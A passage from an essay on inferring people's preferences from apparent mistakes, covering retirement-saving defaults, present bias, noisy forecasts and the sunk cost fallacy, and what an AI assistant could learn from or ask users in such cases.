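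A cost of $200 is in line with research. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Choukhmane that assumes a cost of $250 to explain when workers join and leave these plans. A $250 cost would widen the range slightly, to 2.2 points either side of the default.

If the worker's ideal were 4.5%, he would stay at a 3% default in one company and a 6% default in another, losing $112.50 either way. An observer who used the Boltzmann model and treated the default like any other option would conclude that he liked 3% best in the first company and 6% best in the second. Real employees behave somewhat like this. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that many people hired under automatic enrollment kept both the default rate and the default investment fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. They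 attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as advice.

The range is much wider if the worker is naive about his present bias. Suppose he will be at the company for five years and his loss builds up evenly over the 60 months. Each month he can make the effort now or plan to make it next month. With β = 0.67, next month's effort feels like $134 instead of $200, so he waits unless a month's delay costs him more than about $98. He could lose almost $5,900 by putting off $200 of effort. His ideal savings rate could then be nearly 14%, almost 11 percentage points above the default.

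An assistant that can change the worker's contribution rate on request removes most of the effort. If it asks him how much he wants to save, it can learn more from his answer than from years of his inaction.

### Patient people who look impatient

Both workers might care about their old age as much as about today and still save too little, because they can't picture old age clearly. Gabaix and Laibson's model of patient people with noisy forecasts, which was one possible explanation for the late report, fits retirement even better because retirement is much further away.

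Suppose an event t years from now has a true value u. A person who imagines the event gets an impression, x, which equals u plus random noise. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, but its variance grows with t, because distant events are harder to imagine. The person also has a prior, which is what they would expect of such events before imagining this one. The prior has a mean, μ, and a variance. A rational person gives more weight to whichever source is more reliable:

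estimate = μ + D(t) × (x − μ)

D(t) = 1/(1 + noise variance at t ÷ prior variance)

D(t) is 1 for an event the person sees perfectly and falls toward zero as the noise grows, so estimates of distant events move toward μ. Gabaix and Laibson argue that μ will often be close to zero, partly because good and bad events are both common. If μ is zero, the average estimate is D(t) × u, just as if the person discounted the future.

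If the noise variance grows in proportion to t, D(t) becomes 1/(1 + kt), where k is the noise variance for one year divided by the prior variance. This is the same hyperbolic formula that described Alice and Beth on their way to lunch, but here it arises without any impatience.

The formula produces the same changes of mind as before. Let k be 0.05, and suppose a young worker can spend some money now, when it is worth 5 to her, or keep it for 30 years, when it will be worth 10. On average, she estimates the later value at 10/2.5, or 4, so she spends the money. If she considers the same choice 20 years ahead, she compares 5/2, or 2.5, with 10/3.5, or about 2.9, and plans to save. When the 20 years have passed, she sees the 5 clearly and spends the money.

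A prior that isn't zero can also mislead people. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, hitting a distant pothole would do 4 units of damage, and steering around it would be as bad as 2 units. Most potholes do about 1 unit of damage, and the driver can hardly see this one, so on average the driver estimates the damage at 1.3 units and doesn't steer around it. A worker who has seen mostly comfortable retirements could likewise underestimate a coming shortage of money.

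The worker who plans to save in 20 years doesn't want a commitment device. Unlike a sophisticated present-biased person, she expects her later self to have the same priorities and a clearer view, so she would rather leave the decision open. A commitment would have helped her, but she can't know that. Gabaix and Laibson point out that few products offer commitment for its own sake and that most experiments find little willingness to pay for it. Their model can't explain the Filipino smokers who put their own money at risk, but they accept that present bias exists alongside noisy forecasting.

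In a 2017 version of the paper, Gabaix and Laibson suggest distinguishing noisy forecasts from present bias by watching how people change with experience. Someone with noisy forecasts should become more patient, without wanting to restrict their own future choices. A present-biased person should stay just as impatient, but may come to want a commitment device.

The young worker needs a better forecast. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Liebman and Luttmer, who explained to older workers how much they would gain by delaying their claim to Social Security, the US state pension. A year later, early retirement was four percentage points lower. In another experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing a chore between now and later chose more patiently. But Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge that many financial education programs have had little effect.

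If the nurse's saving reflects noisy forecasts, both of the earlier observers were wrong about her. A perfectly patient person with k = 0.044 would weight retirement 30 years away at 0.43 and save 30%, but she would save 50% if she could foresee retirement clearly. Gabaix and Laibson therefore argue that apparent impatience caused by noisy forecasts gives an observer no reason to count her later years for less.

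### What automatic enrollment adds over a career

A default can lower people's saving as well as raise it. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that half of automatically enrolled participants were still at the default contribution rate and in the default fund three years later. The low rate and cautious fund roughly canceled out the gain from higher participation, although far fewer people had no savings in the plan.

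In a 2024 paper, Choi and colleagues followed savings through job changes and withdrawals. They studied nine US companies that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Automatic increases added 0.2%. Across all nine companies, the full calculation gave an average gain of 0.6% of income. A calculation based only on the first year at work and earlier assumptions about automatic increases would have given 2.6%.

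The gain shrank partly because employees who had to sign up themselves caught up over time. Only 40% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and fewer accepted later ones. Many also left before their employer's contributions became theirs to keep. Departing employees withdrew 42% of the money as cash, even though people under 59½ usually pay income tax and a 10% penalty on such withdrawals.

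Borrowing reduces the gain further. Choi and colleagues cite a large study in which extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the pension saving that automatic enrollment created. If that share applied at these companies, the gain would be about 0.5% of income. The same study found that enrolled people were less likely to get into financial distress, so the extra debt doesn't show that enrollment harmed them overall.

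Nine companies are a small sample, and the long-run figure assumes that people behave the same way in every job. But the main reasons for the shrinkage also appear in much larger datasets. In one dataset of more than 2 million people, 40% of departing workers cashed out their whole account.

These findings fit more than one error model. Employees who sign up late may have been avoiding effort, or waiting until they were likely to stay long enough to keep the employer's contributions. Present bias could explain both why people stay enrolled and why they spend the money when they leave, because opting out takes effort now and a withdrawal brings cash now. But someone between jobs may need the money for rent. An assistant could ask what the cash is for and offer to move the balance to a new retirement account. Moving the balance may do more for the worker's retirement than raising the contribution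 rate by another percentage point.

### Saving more tomorrow

In Save More Tomorrow, a program designed by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, workers agree in advance to save part of their future pay raises. Ludwig and colleagues recount that in its first trial, a financial consultant offered advice to 315 employees, and 286 accepted the offer. Of these, 28% raised their saving at once, 56% joined the program and agreed to start at their next raise, and 16% chose no increase. Those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 13.6% over 40 months, according to *Save more tomorrow* (2004).

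Present bias could explain why a worker won't save more today but agrees to save more later. A patient worker with noisy forecasts would also make that plan, as the example with k = 0.05 showed. A worker with no spare money could also have good reason to wait, because saving more today would mean cutting spending, while saving part of a raise would not. The consultant reported that most of the workers lived from paycheck to paycheck.

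The rise to 13.6% is better evidence of what these workers wanted than a 3% rate set by default would be, because they talked the decision through and agreed to it. But they chose to join, so other workers might not respond the same way. The 16% who declined had the same conversation and reached a different conclusion, and an assistant that enrolled everyone would have treated their answer as a mistake.

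### Whether regret shows a mistake

In *Saving Regret*, Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2018) surveyed roughly 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79, asking how they would save and spend if they could start again from about age 45. To discourage idle wishes, they asked those who would have saved more what they would have spent less on, and let them change their answer if they couldn't have cut anything. After this, 58.5% still wished they had saved more, and only 1.7% would have saved less.

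In *Saving Regret and Procrastination* (2022), the same researchers report that people with traits associated with procrastination regretted their saving about as often as everyone else. If procrastination caused this regret, they should have regretted it more often. Bad luck made much more difference. Among people who had suffered a financial setback and had no windfall, 73% had regrets, compared with 36% of those who had a windfall and no setback. Regret was especially common among people whose finances had suffered from unemployment (77%) or from health problems that limited their work (79%).

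Singapore is a further test because workers and employers there must together put about 37% of earnings into savings accounts. Börsch-Supan, Hurd and Rohwedder (2024) report, in a brief also called *Saving Regret*, that 46% of Singaporeans aged 60 to 74 wished they had saved more, compared with 54% of Americans. Among people who reported no setbacks, the rates were almost the same in the two countries. Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan (2026) conclude in *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore* that regret mainly follows economic shocks, and they find little evidence linking it to procrastination in either country.

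This evidence has weaknesses. The researchers measured procrastination with general questions, such as how often people put things off, and only 5% of the Americans said they never do. Someone can pay every bill on time and still give too little weight to retirement. People may also blame bad luck for a shortage they partly caused, much as the smoker in Heidhues and colleagues' model blames anything except impatience. Still, losing a job is a fairly concrete event, so false memories are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

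Regret after bad luck doesn't show that the original choice was a mistake. The man with the late report could also regret a good bet that he lost. If two 40-year-olds save the same amount with the same information, and only the one who later loses a job regrets it, either both made a mistake or neither did.

Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, objects that judging a choice by what the person could have known at the time rules out later regret by definition, and asks why the earlier judgment should count for more than that of a 70-year-old who has lived with the result. One answer is that a 40-year-old can't act on their own future regret but can learn from the regret of people who are 70 now. Börsch-Supan and colleagues cite figures showing that Americans born late in the baby boom averaged 5.6 spells of unemployment between the ages of 18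 and 48. A worker who expects never to be out of work could correct that forecast today, and may then want to save more.

There is also weak evidence that people save too little even allowing for luck. About 43% of the Americans reported a windfall or other good financial surprise, yet hardly anyone wished they had saved less. If people had planned well for both good and bad luck, we might expect more of the lucky ones to wish that. But people in their sixties and seventies don't yet know how long their money has to last, and it is easy to wish for more money. Economists also disagree about how common undersaving is. Börsch-Supan and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of American households save at least as much as a standard model of lifetime saving recommends.

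### Workers who should save less

Some people would be better off with less in their retirement accounts. Ludwig and colleagues mention people who are about to be evicted or who are going without important medical treatment because of the cost. Others may have a well-funded account elsewhere, or a spouse whose employer offers a better plan. Extra saving might also take money from a child's college fund or from visits to aging parents. A worker who doesn't know that the employer has enrolled them may borrow to replace the money going into the account.

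Suppose the warehouse worker earns $40,000 a year and is $600 behind on his rent. His 3% contribution comes to $100 a month, so ignoring taxes, he could clear the debt in six months by stopping it. An assistant that raised his contribution to 6% would make eviction more likely.

Credit card debt can also change the answer. If he owes $1,000 at 24% interest and his retirement account earns 5%, putting $1,000 into the account instead of paying off the card leaves him $190 worse off after a year. If his employer adds $500, he is $335 better off after a year. But at four of the nine companies that Choi and colleagues studied, employees could keep none of the employer's money until they had worked there for three years. If he left the card unpaid for that long, the debt would grow to about $1,907 and the account to $1,736.

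Contributing too much is also hard to undo. A worker who saves too little this month can save more next month, but can withdraw money from a 401(k) only in limited circumstances while still working for the employer. An assistant should therefore ask about rent, debts and other savings before it suggests a higher contribution rate. If the worker likes the idea but can't afford it yet, the assistant can offer to increase the rate at the next pay raise and check again before doing so.

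For the nurse who saves 30% and the warehouse worker who stays at 3%, the models give these verdicts:

| Model | What they are taken to want | What counts as the error | Whether to act against the choice | What evidence would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | To save 30% (the nurse) and 3% (the warehouse worker) | Random slips away from the rate they like best | No | A different choice when the default changes or when there is no default |
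| Present-biased (β = 0.67) | To save 39% (the nurse) and possibly as much as 14% (the warehouse worker) | Saving 9 points too little (the nurse); putting off a change that is worth the effort (the warehouse worker) | There is a case for a modest increase for the nurse; for the warehouse worker, removing the effort of changing may be enough | The rate they choose for a future pay raise, or an estimate of β from their saving |
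| Resource-rational | To save as much as 50%, if the nurse is patient but can't picture retirement clearly; to save between 1% and 5% (the warehouse worker) | None, if a clearer forecast or a new rate would take more effort than it is worth | No, but better forecasts and an easier way to change the rate would help | A new choice after a clear forecast, or when changing takes no effort |
| Reflective-endorsement | Whatever rate they would choose if they understood their likely pension, risks and debts | Saving less than that, or more | There is a case for it only if they disown the rate and would accept the interference; the regret of unlucky retirees is not enough | Whether they keep the rate after learning about the risks and checking what else they need the money for |

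## A failing project continued because of what was already spent

Someone who keeps paying for a failing project may be giving weight to what they have already spent, which they can't get back. Economics textbooks teach that this sunk cost should have no effect on what a person does next. Someone who saves too little for retirement may be making a different error, giving too little weight to the future.

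Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the money to finish. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing so far, and that an employee had suggested using its last $1 million of research funds to build such a plane. They read about the same rival plane, but only 10 of them (17%) would have gone ahead.

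Finishing a project that loses money can be the right choice. Suppose a woman has paid a developer $9,000 for a recipe app and must pay another $1,000 to finish it. If the finished app will bring in $1,500, she should pay, even though she will lose $8,500 overall. If it will bring in only $600, paying leaves her $400 worse off than if she stopped, however much she has already spent. A better app has just come out, so $600 is the more realistic figure, but she asks her AI assistant to send the $1,000.

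### A fallacy or a taste for finishing

Suppose a single company president would choose at the same rates as the students. At α = 1, odds of 41 to 7 mean that finishing the plane is worth 1.8 more than stopping, and odds of 10 to 50 mean that starting it is worth 1.6 less than not starting. If the future is the same in both cases, no combination of α and a value for the plane can produce both results. An observer using the Boltzmann model has to add a reward of 3.4 for finishing what the company began. The observer then interprets the supposed fallacy as a preference for finishing things, which the president satisfies by spending the last of the money.

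However, the two projects may not have quite the same future. Arkes and Blumer worried that students would expect a $1 million plane to be shoddy, so they asked 60 more students about starting a $10 million one, and again 10 said yes. But this version also raised the amount left to pay, so neither comparison matches the unfinished project in both the plane's quality and the remaining cost. A project 90% complete also has fewer ways left to go wrong.

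Arkes and Blumer also asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41% with the earlier spending and 34% without it. This 7-point difference is too small to explain the choices. The reported test implies that estimates within each group varied by about 22 percentage points. If every student invested when their forecast was above the same cutoff, the average forecast would have to rise by about 44 points to move the share of investors from 17% to 85%.

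Personal pride doesn't seem to explain the gap between finishing and starting either. When the scenario described a company called Acme instead of "your" company, 37 of 58 students (64%) would have finished the plane and 2 of 37 (5%) would have started it. Arkes and Blumer took the drop from 85% to 64% as a sign that people are more prone to the fallacy when the decision is theirs. But students were also less willing to start Acme's plane, and at α = 1 the gap is again 3.4.

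Arkes and Blumer suggest that people find further losses easier to bear once they have lost a lot. The idea comes from prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses. Suppose a loss feels as bad as the square root of its size in thousands of dollars. The woman's $9,000 loss feels like 3 and a $10,000 loss would feel like 3.16, so losing another $1,000 adds only 0.16. Losing that $1,000 would have felt like 1 if she had spent nothing. This predicts that she will take more risks after a loss, but it doesn't show whether she is right to do so.

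### Putting off a painful exit

The present-biased model has no term for past spending. It can still explain why people stay in failing projects, because stopping often hurts now and saves money later.

Suppose that if the woman stopped, she would have to tell her family that the app had failed, which would feel as bad as losing 6 units whenever she did it. Each month of delay costs another 1.5 units in fees. With β = 0.67, stopping next month feels like losing 0.67 × 7.5, or about 5.0 units, which is less than the 6 she would lose by stopping now, so she waits. If she is naive, she waits again every month and has lost 18 units in fees after a year.

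The amount spent can matter indirectly. If she had spent only $90, the discomfort of telling her family might be 2 units. Stopping next month would then feel like 0.67 × 3.5, or 2.3 units, so she would stop now. An observer who compared the two cases might conclude that she was trying not to waste the $9,000, when she was avoiding an embarrassing conversation. If embarrassment is the reason, offering to draft the message to her family could help her more than a lecture on sunk costs.

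### Past spending as a record of forgotten reasons

A person who has forgotten why they started a project can learn something from how much they were willing to pay. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) builds a theory of sunk costs on this idea. An investor sees a forecast of a project's value and the cost of starting it, and later learns the cost of finishing it. If the investor remembers the forecast, they should ignore the starting cost and finish whenever the value exceeds the remaining cost. But an investor who has forgotten the forecast can use the starting cost as a clue, because only a good forecast would have justified a high starting cost.

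Suppose an investor's projects are equally likely to be worth any amount up to $30,000, and the investor starts only those forecast to be worth at least twice their starting cost. A project that cost $2,000 to start had a forecast between $4,000 and $30,000, or $17,000 on average. One that cost $9,000 had a forecast between $18,000 and $30,000, or $24,000 on average. If each project needs another $20,000 to finish and the investor has lost both forecasts, the investor should finish only the $9,000 project. If the investor then finds that project's forecast and it was $18,000, the investor should stop.

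High early spending can also be a reason to stop, if it predicts high costs later. Baliga and Ely cite a survey in which petroleum geologists became less willing to continue exploring as the number of dry wells rose from one to four. An observer therefore needs to know whether the person knowingly accepted a high cost or went over budget.

Baliga and Ely tested the theory on 100 first-year MBA students at the Kellogg School of Management, according to Quartz's *There's actually reason to throw good money after bad*. The students first saw a project's profit and starting cost, and later the cost of finishing. The two costs were unrelated. When students could see all the figures at the second stage, they were less likely to finish projects that had cost more to start, the opposite of the usual mistake. When they had to remember the profit, they were roughly 20% to 30% more likely to finish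 if the starting cost had been high.

The reversal is good evidence that people use past spending to fill gaps in their memory. It doesn't directly explain the aircraft answers, because those students had all the facts. Baliga and Ely suggest that people may carry a habit that works well on average into cases where it doesn't fit. But when their students were shown everything, higher past spending made them less willing to continue, which Baliga and Ely attribute to experience with cost overruns. If habits can push in either direction, we need separate evidence of which one a person has.

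The theory fits organizations well, since managers' reasons for starting a project can be lost when they leave. It also suggests that an assistant can help by showing the user the original forecast, if it has kept a copy. The user then has less reason to rely on the amount spent.

### Staying on course when neither option is clearly better

People often can't rank their options. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025) argue in *Choices without preferences* that such incomplete preferences are neither irrational nor unusual, and that sticking to a course can be a sensible way to act on them.

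Suppose the woman can't decide between the app and writing a cookbook. Adding $500 to either option wouldn't make her prefer it, so she isn't simply indifferent. She drops the app for the cookbook, then returns to the app, and the developer charges her $500 to restart. Each time, she switched to something that was not clearly worse than what she had, but she ends up with the same app and $500 less.

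She could have avoided this by keeping to her current project unless something clearly better came along. Mandler (2025) argues more generally in *The Rationality of Choice* that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from harm by maintaining the status quo. An observer might mistake this policy for the sunk cost fallacy.

The policy gives her no reason to finish when stopping is clearly better, for example if the app will earn $600 and she cares only about money. The policy also depends on which project she chose, not on how much she has spent, so someone who had picked the app yesterday and paid nothing would have the same reason to stay with it.

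IESE Insight's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* defends persistence with examples such as Tu Youyou, who went through some 2,000 traditional Chinese recipes before finding a malaria treatment. But we remember her search because it succeeded. To judge whether persistence is worthwhile, we would also need to count the people who searched for as long and found nothing.

### One error that offsets another

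Present bias can make people give up too soon as well as too late. *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* proposes that honoring sunk costs helps people finish things that present bias would otherwise make them abandon.

Suppose a doctoral student needs one more hard year, which will require 8 units of effort now, to get a degree worth 10 units later. Finishing therefore has a net long-run value of 2. But with β = 0.67, the degree feels worth only 6.7, so finishing feels like a loss of 1.3 and she is inclined to quit. If she also dreads wasting the five years she has already spent, and this dread makes quitting feel like a loss of 2, she finishes.

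An assistant that convinced her the five years were irrelevant would correct the sunk-cost error but leave nothing to offset her present bias, so she would quit and lose 2 units. To help her, it would also have to address the present bias, perhaps by arranging for some of the reward to come sooner.

Her two errors balance only by chance. If the dread were worth 4, she would also finish a degree worth 6.5 and lose 1.5. Baliga and Ely mention a related theory by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people who remember what they did but not why may adopt personal rules to limit present bias. They risk committing themselves too strongly.

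Honoring sunk costs can help someone with a self-control problem, but a particular user may not have one. The account applies best to projects that are hard to finish and worth finishing, such as the degree. Paying $1,000 for an app takes little willpower, so present bias probably isn't pushing the woman to quit.

### Whether the past can give a reason

Some philosophers think that people can be right to honor sunk costs even if they remember everything and have perfect self-control. Thomas Kelly argued in 2004 that a person can reasonably want to keep past sacrifices from having been in vain. Suppose the woman's late brother spent his last summer designing the app. She may want to finish it because he worked on it, a reason she would not have if a stranger had offered her the same unfinished app.

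Ryan Doody's defense concerns how a person's life looks to others. People who keep dropping what they start are hard to understand and seem to make bad decisions, so others may not want to work with them. Someone might therefore finish a project to have a sensible story to tell about it.

The usual reply is that these reasons concern the future. Redeeming a brother's work and keeping a good reputation are both results of finishing, so ordinary decision theory can count them, while the money already spent remains irrelevant in itself. A defender can accept this and point out that the past still determines which results are available, since people can redeem a sacrifice only if someone made it. If so, an observer can't call a choice a fallacy just because past spending influenced it.

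Finishing a project may not redeem what was spent on it. A plane that nobody buys doesn't redeem the $10 million spent building it. The argument for continuing can also get stronger as losses grow, because every further loss adds to what a person wants to redeem. Arkes and Blumer recall that some Americans opposed ending the Vietnam War before total victory because they thought it would waste the lives already lost. Continuing the war would kill more people, and each death would strengthen the same argument.

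In *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity*, Mattei (2026) found in three preregistered studies that people persist with failing plans to protect their reputations and relationships, especially when others have also invested. The tendency faded when nobody was watching and participants owed nobody anything. Mattei also found that voters reward leaders who stay committed, so continuing a failing project may benefit a politician but harm the public.

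Many people also say they want to avoid waste. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and could eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would have eaten the $5 dinner and 2 the $3 dinner. The 21 lost nothing by their choice, since the dinners were the same. In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later studies by Arkes, participants in one scenario rated minimizing waste as their most important reason. This shows that some people readily endorse the motive, but they may not have considered what stopping would actually waste.

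Under the reflective-endorsement model, much depends on what the woman says after thinking it over. If she wants to finish her brother's work and thinks $400 is a fair price, she would endorse paying. She might also endorse it if she had promised the app to a friend's cooking school. But the only reason she gives may be that stopping would waste the $9,000. If she then sees that the $9,000 is gone either way and would rather keep the $1,000, paying it is an error.

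### How well the effect holds up

Most of the classic evidence comes from imaginary decisions, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning one of the trips for free, 44 of 86 (51%) chose the one valued at $100. They had spent nothing, so a sunk cost can't explain their choice. Perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

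Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real theater tickets. After people asked for a $15 season ticket, they gave some of them, chosen at random, a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while each discount group used 3.3. The design is good because the groups should have been equally keen on theater. But the experiment included only 54 people, and the differences were barely significant on a one-sided test and had disappeared by the second half of the season.

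Experiments with real money have given mixed results. Baliga and Ely cite one in which the effect almost vanished when researchers made it obvious that the cost was sunk. In another, people who could keep buying into a bet often stopped once their losses equaled the prize.

A person who honors sunk costs in one situation may not do so in another. In *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, Białek and Biesiada (2025) gave sets of standard scenarios to 395 people and measured how consistently each set captured a single tendency. The scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.57, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Some inconsistency was to be expected in the first experiment, because its set included versions of the aircraft scenario with no past spending. The second experiment left these out, and the scores were even lower.

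These results don't disprove the average effect. In the first experiment, apparently about 79% of participants would have finished the plane and 37% would have started it. At α = 1 the gap is 1.9, smaller than the original 3.4 but in the same direction. But the low scores suggest that the extra value in the Boltzmann model isn't a stable taste that an assistant could measure once and apply everywhere. For example, a user who finishes every bad film may have no trouble closing a failing business.

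Another classic finding has held up only in part. In 1976 Barry Staw reported that people put more money into a failing business division if they had chosen it themselves. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated his experiment with 400 people. Some participants chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and others learned that a previous manager had chosen. All of them then saw how the divisions had performed and split another $20 million between the two.

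| Average amount given to the division chosen earlier | It had done well | It had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant had chosen it | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
| Previous manager had chosen it | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

Participants gave more money to a division they had chosen, as in Staw's study. But they gave less to a division that had done badly, whereas Staw's participants had given more. Having chosen the division also did not make a significantly bigger difference when it had done badly. The typical participant therefore moved money away from a failing division, though perhaps too slowly.

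### People who were keener from the start

Even real behavior can falsely suggest a sunk cost effect. Suppose 200 people start a difficult course. Half are keen, and 90% of the remaining keen students stay each month. The other half are lukewarm, and only 50% of those remaining stay each month. In the first month, 70% of students stay. After three months about 85 students are left, 73 of them keen, so 84% stay for the next month. An observer might conclude that the time already spent made people more committed, although nobody's commitment had changed.

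*Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument against a well-known 2018 study of mice, rats and humans. In that study, the animals waited for food and the humans waited for short videos. Each subject learned how long the wait would be, up to 30 seconds, and could accept or skip it. After accepting, they could still leave at any time. With 10 seconds left to wait, subjects were more likely to stay if they had already waited 15 seconds than if they had waited 5.

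The two groups had accepted different offers, however. Someone with 10 seconds left after waiting 15 had accepted a 25-second wait, which probably took more motivation than accepting a 15-second one. The group that had waited longer had also had more time to lose interest and leave, so those who remained were likely to be the keenest. Ott and colleagues simulated an agent whose willingness to wait varied at random and that left whenever it fell below the time remaining. The agent ignored the time already spent, yet it showed the same pattern as the subjects.

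Some of the researchers behind the 2018 study replied in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022). They changed the simulation so that the agent accepted every offer. This reduced the selection for high initial motivation, but the apparent sunk cost effect stayed just as strong. They concluded that selection wasn't the cause, and that the simulated agent was sensitive to time spent after all, because each second it waited lowered the willingness it needed to stay.

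This part of the reply is not convincing. The required willingness fell because less time remained, which is a reason about the future. Also, accepting every offer removes only one kind of selection. While an agent waits, its willingness drifts up or down, and it leaves if that drops too low, so the agents still waiting after 15 seconds are disproportionately those whose willingness rose. Ott and colleagues had pointed out this second kind of selection, but Redish and colleagues measured only differences in willingness at the start.

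Redish and colleagues have better evidence from real subjects. When they fitted the simulation to individual mice and rats, it could match the animals' apparent sensitivity to sunk costs only if it got wrong how readily they quit in general. In most of their datasets, the effect appeared mainly when the remaining wait was longer than the subject would normally accept. It also disappeared in people who had to watch for a change in a button's color while they waited. The simple simulation is therefore probably incomplete. But a more elaborate model of changing motivation might fit better, so the waiting experiments don't settle whether the time already spent made anyone stay.

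*Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* reports the effect in two species of monkey. Monkeys are unlikely to worry about having made a public commitment, so if they do honor sunk costs, concern for reputation can't be the whole explanation.

Selection could also affect the replication of Staw's experiment. Participants who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while many of those who inherited a choice would have disagreed with it. The first group might have given the division more money later because they still thought well of it, rather than to justify themselves.

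### Two experiments on mental effort

Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) make the most recent large claim for sunk costs in effort in *Throwing good effort after bad*. They ran one experiment with 36 people in a laboratory and another with 89 people online. Participants decided whether to take on "projects", each with a stated chance of success between 40% and 60%. To complete a project, they had to solve an arithmetic problem. In some projects, they then saw a new chance of success and had to either solve a second problem or abandon the project. The researchers told them that they could earn $1 for each success among five randomly selected projects.

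Participants were much more willing to solve a problem if they had already solved one for the same project. For a project with a 50% chance of success, the fitted model implies that willingness rose from about 75% to 93% in the laboratory and from about 62% to 93% online. In the Boltzmann model, the earlier effort added about 1.5 to the log-odds of being willing in the laboratory and about 2.1 online.

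This comparison is open to the selection argument because participants made a second decision only if they had accepted the project at first. The second decisions therefore leave out the moments when someone was tired, bored or unwilling to do arithmetic, while the first decisions include them. The statistical model allows for some people being keener than others, but not for a person's keenness changing from moment to moment.

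The two decisions also differed in how much work participants could expect. At the first, they didn't know whether they would have to solve a second problem, which two of the three types of project required. At the second, they knew that one more problem would complete the project. A person who cared only about the future would be more willing to continue than to start, because continuing took less work on average.

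Bogdanov and colleagues also compared projects that had begun with a hard problem with those that had begun with an easier one. In both experiments, participants facing a hard second problem were more likely to continue if the first had also been hard. When the second problem was easier, the difficulty of the first made no difference. This comparison avoids the uncertainty about whether there would be a second problem, since by then everyone knew there was one.

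The study doesn't avoid selection. People who accept a hard first problem are, at that moment, more willing to do hard arithmetic than people who accept an easy one. We would expect this difference to matter most when the second problem is also hard, which is what the researchers found. They discuss other explanations, including extra time spent and confidence gained from practice. Requiring everyone to solve a first problem of randomly assigned difficulty would remove the selection.

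The aircraft and theater ticket studies don't have this weakness, because the students didn't decide whether the imaginary company had spent money, and the ticket buyers got their discounts at random. So the evidence is good that past spending changes what people say they would do, but weaker that it changes what they do with their own money and effort.

### The last $1,000

The woman's assistant can show her the forecast she made before the project began and what it knows about the rival app. It could also ask whether she would pay $1,000 for the finished app if she were starting today. If she still wants to pay, she may have a reason the assistant hadn't considered, such as her brother's work.

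Refusing to send the money would be a poor way to save her $400, because if the developer took other work, she might lose her chance to finish the project. Intervening is easier to justify if the project has no clear end and each payment leads to another. She could then set a limit on further spending, which the assistant could enforce as a commitment device. A later section describes a trial of AI advice on sunk costs.

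For the woman who asks to pay the last $1,000, the models give these verdicts:

| Model | What she is taken to want | What counts as the error | Whether to act against the choice | What evidence would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | To finish, by a margin of 1.8 if she is like the students, which includes 3.4 for finishing what she began | Random slips, including the 15% of occasions when she would stop | No | Her choices about other unfinished projects, if they show no such taste |
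| Present-biased (β = 0.67) | Whatever has the higher long-run value, which is stopping if the app will earn $600 and only money matters | Putting off a painful exit; the amount spent is irrelevant | No, because making the exit easier may be enough | Whether she stops when someone else handles the exit, or whether she tends to give up on worthwhile projects too soon |
| Resource-rational | To finish, if the $9,000 is her best evidence that the app is worthwhile, or if neither option is clearly better | Relying on the $9,000 when she could easily check the forecast, or continuing when stopping is clearly better | No, but the assistant should show her the forecast | The original forecast, and whether she accepted the high cost knowingly or suffered an overrun |
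| Reflective-endorsement | To finish, if she would still value redeeming past work or keeping a promise; otherwise to keep the $1,000 | Paying only because she thinks that stopping would waste the $9,000 | There is a case for it only if she disowns the payment and would accept the interference | Whether she still wants to pay after seeing that the $9,000 is gone either way |

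## Gathering evidence that tells the models apart

The woman with the unfinished app may want to honor her brother's work, dread telling her family, or have forgotten her own forecast. Her request to pay looks the same in each case, so an assistant needs other evidence. The table lists seven tests, roughly from the easiest to run to the hardest. The reflective-endorsement model doesn't predict behavior, so its column gives the result that would suggest an error.

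| Test | Boltzmann | Present-biased | Resource-rational | Reflective-endorsement: sign of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the person's forecast with what they do | Misses in both directions | Too optimistic if naive, accurate if sophisticated | Accurate in familiar situations, too optimistic if the future is hard to picture | They disown the choice when they see the gap |
| Ask what they would do if starting today | The same, apart from noise | Different, if stopping hurts now | Different, if changing course takes effort | They would not start, and see no other reason to continue |
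| Compare choices made in advance and on the spot | The same on average | More patient in advance | The same, unless news arrives or the future is hard to picture | They still stand by the advance choice afterwards |
| Add further considerations | Random changes | No change, if they knew the facts | A change, if looking for the facts took too much effort | The choice moves and stays moved |
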